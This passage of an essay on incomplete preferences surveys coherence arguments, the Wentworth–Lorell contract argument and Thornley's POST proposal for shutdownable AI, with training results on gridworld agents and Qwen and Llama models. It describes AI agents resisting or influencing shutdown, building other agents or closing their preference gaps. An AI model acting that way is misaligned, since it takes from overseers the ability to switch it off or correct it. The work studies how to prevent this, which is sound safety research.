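Suppose an observer describes the agent by assigning one number to each item and adding the numbers in each pair. For each acceptable pair, some assignment gives that pair the highest total, but no single assignment does so for all three. A and B+ would need the same number, and so would A+ and B, which is impossible because A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B.

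One sequence of choices is therefore weak evidence. Thornley's example of behaviour that seems incompatible with complete preferences is an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for B+. A reader pointed out that a maximiser who likes A best could have made the same trades if the detour left it no worse off. To reveal a gap, an observer must make fresh offers in both directions, with small improvements, and check that earlier offers aren't affecting the answers.

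Observers often can't choose which options an agent is offered. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro 2025) studies how to test for incomplete preferences when the menus are fixed. It shows that checking whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard without completeness. So even if an agent still leaves some options unranked, ordinary records of its behaviour may not be enough to establish that.

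The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal to use gaps to make an AI system willing to shut down. Wentworth wants a system that never spends resources to make someone press its shutdown button or to stop them from pressing it, but still pursues its other goals. That behaviour requires a gap between outcomes where the button is pressed and outcomes where it isn't. Petersen answers that the proposal uses gaps to stop the system from caring about the probabilities of shutdown at different times, so what it permits at the outset matters too.

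The mirror case supports Wentworth's worry. Let A and A+ be outcomes with the button unpressed, and B an outcome with it pressed. Keeping A is dominated, so Petersen's rule requires the system to get the button pressed. The system may then choose either B or A+. Petersen acknowledges that his rule isn't enough by itself for safe shutdown. Thornley's proposal includes further requirements, and Petersen hadn't yet worked out formally how an agent that met all of them would behave.

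### How far gaps can close

Petersen calls the loss of permitted options through repeated choice "trammelling". He and Eric Chen argue informally that an agent that knows the possible branches of its decision tree isn't trammelled. In Chang's pump, A and B are permitted at the start but A− isn't, so the agent doesn't lose a permitted option when it later refuses A−.

Unforeseen options are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent thinks it has a single choice between A and B, picks B, and then discovers that it can swap B for A−, which is worse than A. To avoid ending up with A− when it could have had A, it must keep B. It therefore reliably chooses B over A−, although it doesn't rank them and didn't plan for this choice.

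Suzumura consistency is also no longer enough to prevent avoidable losses. Suppose a ≻ c ≻ b, but a and b are unranked. The agent picks b over a, then learns it can swap b for c. It makes the swap because it prefers c to b, but it could have had a, which it prefers to c. If its preferences were transitive, it would have chosen a over b.

Petersen therefore assumes transitivity and extends his rule to take newly discovered branches into account. For trees without chance events, he proves three limits on how far gaps can close:

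1. If the new branches lead only to results the agent could already reach, its choice between acceptable results stays free.
2. If the new branches lead to new results, its choice stays free between options that are all unranked against each other, provided that it prefers no other option, available or not, to any of them.
3. If comparability is transitive, the agent always has a free choice between at least as many options as there are separate classes of comparable options.

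Transitive comparability means that if the agent can rank x against y and y against z, it can also rank x against z. Options then fall into classes, with every pair ranked within a class and no pair ranked across classes. The egg with different amounts of money could form one class, and the album with different amounts of money another. An option can be worse than one the agent gave up only if both are in the same class, so the best option in each class is never ruled out for that reason.

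This assumption excludes many ordinary gaps. Most people would prefer the egg with a million dollars to either the album or the egg alone, but they may still have a gap between the egg and the album. The third limit doesn't cover them. The second doesn't help either if they could always have more money, because there would then always be a better option than any they are offered.

The third limit is better suited to gaps that no amount of money can settle, such as the one Thornley wants between pressing and not pressing the button. Even for those gaps, it protects only the best option in each class. The agent that gave up A still has to choose B over A−, because A− isn't the best option with an egg.

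## Whether committee members would contract into one utility maximiser

Planning ahead can keep an agent with gaps in its preferences from following dominated plans, but a committee that votes on each trade as it arrives still passes up gains that all its members want. The members could get those gains by agreeing to change how the committee decides. If they kept making such agreements until no further one would help, the committee might come to act as a single utility maximiser.

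### Soares's argument

Soares made this argument to Wentworth in their debate about markets. He says Alice and Bob, the traders whose separate vetoes lost them two extra peppers, would accept both trades if they cared about peppers. Alice would then give Bob one of the two, and each would have one more pepper.

Wentworth objected that Alice and Bob would need a way to pay each other at something other than market prices. Soares replied that they would work hard to set one up, and that they don't always need one. Suppose the market will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and takes $1 from Bob, and the other does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains $499,999.50 on average, even if they can never pay each other. Once the offer arrives, whoever loses $1 would be better off vetoing it, but Soares expects good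 enough reasoners to keep to the agreement without enforcement.

The members' utility functions don't determine how to share a gain, because each function's scale is arbitrary. Soares accepts this and says that the members also need a shared idea of fairness. For example, when two people split a sum, each could get a utility halfway between those of their best and worst deals, a rule that doesn't depend on the scales.

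Wentworth also pointed out that the pancreas and the thalamus won't start making side deals in ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps, but his argument is about agents that can notice a gain and negotiate for it.

### A contract about anchovies

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell accept Soares's conclusion. Wentworth now says he was mistaken in 2019 when he wrote that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not follow a dominated strategy. Their example is a committee of the two of them, who must choose a pizza together.

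| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Someone occasionally offers John and David a random pizza in exchange for the one they hold, and either can veto the swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes anchovy when they hold mushroom, and David vetoes pepperoni when they hold anchovy.

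John and David sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The committee now ranks every pair of toppings, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

To see why both might sign, suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with probability 1/2 each, and get one offer, equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. Under the old rule they swap only mushroom for pepperoni. Under the contract they also swap mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni.

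| Rule | End with mushroom | End with pepperoni | End with anchovy | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 2 1/6 | 1 2/3 |
| Both waive the agreed veto | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2 1/3 | 1 5/6 |

The chance of anchovy stays the same because the two new swaps are equally likely, and one adds an anchovy pizza while the other removes one. The only overall change is that a probability of 1/6 moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Each member likes pepperoni one point better than mushroom, so each gains 1/6 of a point on average.

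The same contract can hurt one of them if the odds are different. If they start with mushroom with probability 3/4, John's concession matters more often than David's. The chance of anchovy rises from 1/4 to 5/12, and John's average utility falls from 2 to about 1.92, so he won't sign.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a random draw. Under the contract, David waives his veto for certain, but John waives his only with probability 1/3. The swaps into and out of anchovy then balance again, so its chance stays at 1/4. A probability of 1/12 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, so David and John each gain 1/12.

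Other contracts would also help both of them. With these utilities, John gains if his probability of waiving is below 2/3, and David gains if it is above 1/6. Within this range, John prefers a lower probability and David a higher one. The contract that leaves anchovy unchanged helps both of them however strongly each feels about anchovy, because it only replaces mushroom with pepperoni.

These contracts fit Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums of the members' utilities. Adding David's and John's utilities with equal weights gives 0 for cheese, 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy, 5 for pepperoni and 8 for sausage, which is the ranking in the first contract. The contract with the random draw corresponds to giving John twice David's weight. Mushroom and anchovy then have the same total, so the committee can accept or refuse a swap between them without lowering the sum.

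### From one contract to a utility function

The general argument applies to any finite set of options in which an agent prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of them. No utility function can represent these preferences.

1. With probability p, add a preference for C over A. With probability q, add a preference for B over C. Raising p makes the agent end with C more often, and raising q makes it end with C less often.
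2. Set both probabilities to 1. If the agent now ends with C more often than it originally did, lower p until the original frequency returns. If it ends with C less often, lower q instead. The frequency changes continuously, so some value must work.
3. The agent now ends with C as often as before, but some of the probability of A has moved to B, which it prefers.
4. While any such triple remains, another change of this kind is available. Once there are none, a utility function fits the agent.

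Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a utility maximiser is stable, because any other committee has a reason to sign another contract. They allow one exception, for committees whose members fail to agree on a contract.

The process may need more steps than the pizza example suggests. Under the random-draw contract, John keeps his veto two times out of three, which leaves mushroom and anchovy unranked. One utility function still fits the five pizzas if it gives mushroom and anchovy the same number. But adding mushroom plus ten cents to the menu may create a new triple, and David and John would then need another contract.

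### What the members have to know

The essay presents its argument as a sketch and discusses several problems with it. The most important is that David and John are short-sighted when they trade, comparing only the two pizzas involved in each offer, but far-sighted when they sign the contract, giving up vetoes for the sake of later offers. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination makes sense if something else sets the agent's preferences in advance, such as a designer, evolution or a training process.

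If the members also look ahead when they trade, the utilities of the pizzas are no longer enough to specify the contract. Suppose people can ask for specific swaps, and many vegetarians want to swap their sausage pizzas for mushroom ones. David and John should be glad to get a mushroom pizza, although neither likes it much. The value of that pizza depends on how many such offers are still to come, and falls if David and John learn that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought. The contract would have to be a policy for responding to such news rather than a fixed ranking.

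Later trades can also upset the balance between the two concessions. Say the chances of starting with mushroom and anchovy are equal again, but there are three offers instead of one. If both waive their vetoes, they have more chances to trade anchovy for pepperoni. The probability of ending with anchovy falls from 27/54 to 15/54, and David's average utility drops from about 2.35 to 2.26. He should therefore waive his veto only with probability 13/25, which keeps the probability of ending with anchovy at 27/54 and gains each of them about 0.13. So they need some idea of how many offers are coming before they can write the contract.

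The argument also assumes that John and David have the same beliefs. Suppose there will be one offer, and John is sure they will start with mushroom while David is sure they will start with anchovy. Each expects to make a concession and get nothing for it, so neither will sign. As Wentworth and Lorell note, different beliefs also make other deals possible, and John and David could bet on the starting pizza. But that is a different contract, and nobody has shown that bets always lead to a complete ranking.

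The members gain nothing if one of the two swaps can never happen. A reader of the essay gave the example of two men on a desert island who both prefer living to dying. They can't agree that one will die now and be brought back in a later trade. Gaps of this kind can remain however much the members bargain.

Another reader pointed out that the random draw can make the members miss an improvement they both want. Suppose offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni are three times as common as offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, so David waives his veto only a third of the time. If each offer then arrives once, with mushroom for anchovy first, the committee stops at anchovy two times out of three, although both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The reply was that the argument requires only some contract that improves on the vetoes, and that the members may find a better one.

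The members could agree that David must accept pepperoni whenever they got the anchovy pizza by trading a mushroom one. They would then gain each time both offers arrive in order. But they would treat anchovy differently depending on how they got it, so this better contract gives them a plan with a hidden state, which records where the anchovy pizza came from, rather than a single ranking of the pizzas.

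### Whether the problem is the gaps or the veto

Thornley objects that the argument covers only the decision rule of vetoing any trade that immediately leaves some member worse off. Under his own rule, which forbids dominated plans, an agent can accept anchovy as a step towards getting pepperoni without ranking anchovy against mushroom.

Wentworth answered that an agent may look ahead and still not know which offers will come. When David and John hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, they don't know whether pepperoni will follow. Thornley responds by treating the swap as a gamble. If pepperoni follows with probability t, and they have agreed to take it, the swap is worth 3 − t to David and 1 + 2t to John. David prefers that to mushroom for any t, and John prefers it when t is above 1/2. Below 1/2 the pair still has no preference, and keeping mushroom isn't a dominated choice.

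In the one-offer example, however, nobody goes from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni. The gain comes from combining what happens when they start with mushroom with what happens when they start with anchovy. They get this gain under Thornley's rule only if they choose a plan before they know which pizza they will start with. In that case the rule excludes the plan of keeping both vetoes, as the contract does. So how early an agent plans matters at least as much as whether it has gaps.

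Thornley then presents Wentworth and Lorell with a dilemma. An agent that sees an opportunity coming can take it under his rule without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't see it coming won't know that it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change. The remaining case, which Wentworth and Lorell mention themselves, is one where a far-sighted designer or training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley grants that a designer might complete the agent's preferences. The older coherence arguments were supposed to show that the agent would do so on its own, and he denies this.

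Even a designer can't always help by choosing a ranking. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, an agent that picks the album over the egg can then take the egg plus a dollar. In the other, an agent that picks the egg can then take the album plus a dollar. An agent that ranks the egg first misses the gain in the first situation, and one that ranks the album first misses it in the second. An agent that chooses at random also misses it half the time, so Thornley concludes that completing its preferences wouldn't make a missed gain less likely.

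But this doesn't help a committee with vetoes. If it holds the egg in the first situation and the album in the second, it refuses the first swap in both and misses the gain. If it instead ranked the album just above the egg, and below the egg plus a dollar, it would get the gain in the first situation and lose nothing in the second. Thornley's example is good evidence that a ranking is a poor substitute for planning, but Wentworth and Lorell are right that the simple veto wastes opportunities.

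### A prisoner's dilemma between the members

Even when every member would gain from a contract, each may prefer to break it while the others keep it. Suppose a committee has two members who both value a dollar at 1. One values A at 10 and B at 0, and the other values A at 0 and B at 10. With probability 1/2, the committee will hold A and be offered B plus a dollar in exchange. Otherwise, it will hold B and be offered A plus a dollar. In either case, only the member who prefers what the committee already holds wants to veto the trade.

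| What the members do | First member's average | Second member's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both veto | 5 | 5 |
| Neither vetoes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the first vetoes | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the second vetoes | 0.5 | 10.5 |

The members face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by using the veto, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither uses it than if both do. With no way to enforce an agreement, they will both veto, and the committee will still have gaps in its preferences.

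There are four standard ways out:

1. The members face the same choice repeatedly, with no known last round.
2. They have a credible way to commit themselves, such as a court that enforces contracts.
3. They are copies of each other, so each can expect the other to reason in the same way and reach the same decision.
4. They can read each other's source code. Two programs can then cooperate in a single round if each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will.

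Repetition sustains the agreement only if members expect it to go on for a long time. A member who keeps the agreement when the draw goes against him gets 1 instead of 10, a loss of 9. If breaking it would mean vetoes from then on, each later round is worth 6 to him with the agreement and 5 without it. To make up the loss, he must expect at least nine more rounds, which requires at least a 90 percent chance after each round that another will follow.

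These conditions suggest that some committees will merge more easily than others. Business partners can enforce a contract in court. Copies of one program are alike and may be able to inspect each other. Traders who meet once and don't trust each other have none of these advantages. The parts of one person's mind, or one person at different times, are in between, because they are similar and deal with each other often but can't sign contracts. So the argument is strongest for artificial agents whose parts are similar and can inspect each other.

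### Bargaining costs and attachments

Negotiating can also make a contract not worth signing. If David and John each lose 0.1 by drawing it up, signing is worthwhile when each gains 1/6 but not when each gains 1/12. Some people dislike bargaining itself or leaving decisions to a random draw, and may prefer to keep their vetoes.

Private information is a more serious obstacle. When the two could agree on any probability between 1/6 and 2/3, John has a reason to exaggerate how much he hates anchovy, and David how much he loves it. Here exaggerating affects only how they divide the gain, because a probability of 1/3 suits them both however they feel about anchovy. In other bargains, it can prevent a deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary scheme without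 an outside subsidy ensures that every beneficial sale takes place.

Wentworth and Lorell use such missed gains to challenge economists who say that a market has no representative agent. If it has none, its traders could all gain from a contract, and whoever arranged it could keep a share, so Wentworth and Lorell ask why these economists aren't rich yet. For example, a broker might approach neighbours who all block each other's building projects and offer them a lottery that each prefers to the deadlock. The question is fair, but the broker's fee has to come out of the gain. If finding out what everyone wants costs more than the contract is worth, the market can lack a representative agent without offering anyone an easy profit.

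Some refusals to trade aren't missed gains. One reader described a man who is going to have children and doesn't yet mind which ones. Once he has them, he would refuse to go back in time and have different ones, even if they would be just as good and he got half a cent as well. On Wentworth and Lorell's argument, he should take a pill now that would make him accept such offers later. The reader objected that the swap would wipe out people who already exist, and that the man is right to care about that.

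The example doesn't refute the mathematics, because "these children, after erasing the others" is a different outcome from "these children from the start". But it does limit the argument, because a contract helps only if the members don't mind the swap itself. An outsider who sees a member refuse to swap can't tell whether the refusal is a wasteful veto or a reasonable attachment without deciding what it is reasonable to care about, as with Maurice and his holidays.

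### Using gaps to keep an AI system shutdownable

Wentworth says he returned to the question because of Thornley's entry in the AI Alignment Awards contest. Thornley proposed that an AI system with the right gaps in its preferences would let people turn it off. This idea fails if agents tend to close their gaps, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that either gaps can't provide this kind of safety or someone has to find a way around their argument.

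The shutdown problem is that a system with almost any goal can usually achieve more of it while it is running, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Thornley proved a theorem about when this happens. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six assumptions behind it:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on the menu.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
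3. It prefers higher chances of better lotteries.
4. Moving probability between lotteries it ranks as equal doesn't matter to it.
5. It plans by backward induction.
6. It cares only about what results from interfering with the shutdown button, and not about the interference itself.

Under these conditions, an agent near the button acts on its preferences between the resulting lotteries. If it expects to do more good by staying on, it will prefer to prevent shutdown.

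*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down, and its length is how long that takes. The agent may have strong preferences between two trajectories of the same length, such as making five paperclips or making four before shutting down at noon, but it has none between trajectories of different lengths. This lack of preference has to be a gap rather than a tie, because with a tie, one extra paperclip would make the agent prefer the longer trajectory.

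The agent could still resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent never chooses between guaranteed run lengths. Whatever it does, it gives every possible length some probability, so it chooses between lotteries. His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it loses one paperclip but makes a longer run much more likely.

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Chance of late shutdown | Paperclips if late | Average |
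|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, even though, for each length taken separately, allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip. Thornley calls an agent neutral if it always chooses the option that does at least as well for every length and better for some. A neutral agent therefore allows shutdown, and in general it never accepts a loss to change the chances of different lengths.

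Thornley gets from POST to neutrality by assuming that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to shift the odds between them. If a wheel will decide the flavour of your free ice cream and you have no preference among the flavours, you wouldn't give the vendor a dollar to bias the wheel. He thinks training will encourage this attitude, since users don't want a robot to bribe a barista for the right-hand one of two identical cups of coffee.

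The principle is convincing for ties but more demanding for gaps. A committee might have one member who badly wants a long run and another who badly wants a short one, while both like paperclips. The first prefers Resist and the second prefers Allow, so the committee has no preference and will keep to its default, whether that is to allow shutdown or resist it. A neutral agent chooses Allow whatever the default is.

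No unanimous committee of expected-utility maximisers behaves like Thornley's agent, because such committees satisfy Independence and his agent can't. Suppose one lottery gives a short run with probability 0.9 and a long run with probability 0.1, and another reverses the odds. A neutral agent has no preference between them, but it would prefer either one if that one were slightly improved, so it is indifferent. The first lottery is equivalent to a 0.8 chance of a short run and a 0.2 chance of an even gamble between the two lengths. The second is the same except that the 0.8 chance is of a long run. Independence would then require the agent to be indifferent between the two lengths, but POST requires a preferential gap between them. Thornley uses a weaker version of Independence, which compares only lotteries with the same odds of each length.

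### Whether the gaps would last

In his contest entry, Thornley had conceded part of Wentworth and Lorell's case. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist losing that preference, because without it the agent would later choose y. But an agent with a gap between x and y could come to prefer x without doing anything it now dislikes, so its preferences give it no reason to keep the gap. He called this a serious limitation and suggested training agents to want to keep their current pattern of preferences, though he wouldn't want to rely on that.

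Neutrality offers better protection against an agent turning itself into one that resists shutdown. The new version would use up paperclips to change how long it is likely to run, leaving fewer paperclips however long it actually runs. A neutral agent avoids giving up paperclips for that purpose, so it has a reason not to make the change.

A contract also has less to improve. A stronger condition, Neutrality+, adds up the agent's utilities for each length and ignores how likely the lengths are. In the paperclip example, Allow scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Resist scores 0 + 2 = 2. Neutrality+ ranks almost every pair of lotteries over the same finite set of lengths, and those are the only choices Thornley expects a competent agent to face. The agent's preferential gaps are between outcomes it never gets to choose for certain.

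However, ignoring the probability of early shutdown can be expensive. Thornley describes an agent that manages a user's bank balance. Exploit earns $1 at once and nothing later. Invest earns $3 later, but only if the agent is still running. If dollars count equally at each length, Invest scores 0 + 3 and Exploit scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests. That is sensible in his example, where the probability of early shutdown is 1 percent. But the agent would make the same choice if the probability were 99 percent, when Invest would earn 3 cents on average and Exploit would earn a dollar. Designers can change how much each length counts, but if they made those weights depend on the probability of shutdown, the agent would no longer be neutral. A company that trains its agents to make money would therefore have a reason to train neutrality away.

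Neutrality doesn't always prevent resistance. An agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient, though Thornley thinks having several separate ways to shut it down would solve this. An agent might also treat surviving as evidence of its own power. If it expects to make 10 paperclips when it resists and survives, but only 3 when it allows shutdown and survives, resisting no longer does worse for every length. Thornley argues that surviving after a token effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would be very unlikely to succeed. This is plausible, but it depends on how the agent interprets the evidence.

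The agent could also build other agents that aren't neutral, since POST alone doesn't rule this out. Thornley replies that it's much easier for the agent to copy itself than to build something different, and that people could watch for attempts to train new agents.

### Training results

The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agent goes through the same small task many times and can't see which lengths it chose before, so it can't simply alternate. In round i, collecting a coin of value c earns

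λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a number below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent collects everything it can. In the second round, repeating the first length earns 0.95 and switching earns 1.05. Because the reward is divided by m, a long run with more coins earns no more than a short run with fewer. So the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability, whatever the coins are worth, and then collect as much as possible.

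Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents in gridworlds, which are small mazes with coins and a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to randomise and to collect coins. But each agent trained in a single maze, so the experiments did not show whether the behaviour would carry over to new mazes.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 others. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths and 0 when it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality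 in the test mazes under two standard training algorithms, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored close to 0. The agents with the new reward were also 11 and 18 percent more useful in the test mazes, perhaps because randomising kept them from memorising the training mazes.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They were trained on 2,048 prompts, each offering a good and a bad option for both a short run and a long run. On 500 new prompts of the same kind, Qwen's probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost always chose the better option for the length they picked.

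The more important test used another 500 prompts with the same structure as Allow and Resist. The models could make a longer run more likely, which raised their average score but lowered the score for each run length. They had no training on prompts like these.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
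| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest answer | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

These changes are large, and extra randomness alone can't explain them, because it would have moved Llama's 0.42 towards 0.5. But a neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, and both models still had a substantial probability of doing so. In an earlier experiment on a smaller Llama model, with prompts that openly described its ability to influence a human overseer, the rate fell from 91 to 47 percent.

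In control prompts where influencing shutdown gave a better score for every length, Qwen favoured influencing it, as a neutral agent should, but Llama still tended not to. Llama may have learned to avoid anything that changes when shutdown happens. That is safer in some ways, but it isn't neutrality and could make Llama less useful.

The results bear on the case that Thornley and Wentworth both take seriously, in which training sets the agent's preferences. Ordinary rewards produced agents that prefer one length to another, as Wentworth and Lorell would expect, but a different reward produced agents that choose between lengths almost at random. So whether training closes gaps depends on what it rewards. But none of these agents had a chance to rewrite its own preferences or bargain over them. One could test this directly by training the near-random agents further with an ordinary reward,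 or letting them choose their own training, and then measuring whether they still chose evenly between the two lengths.
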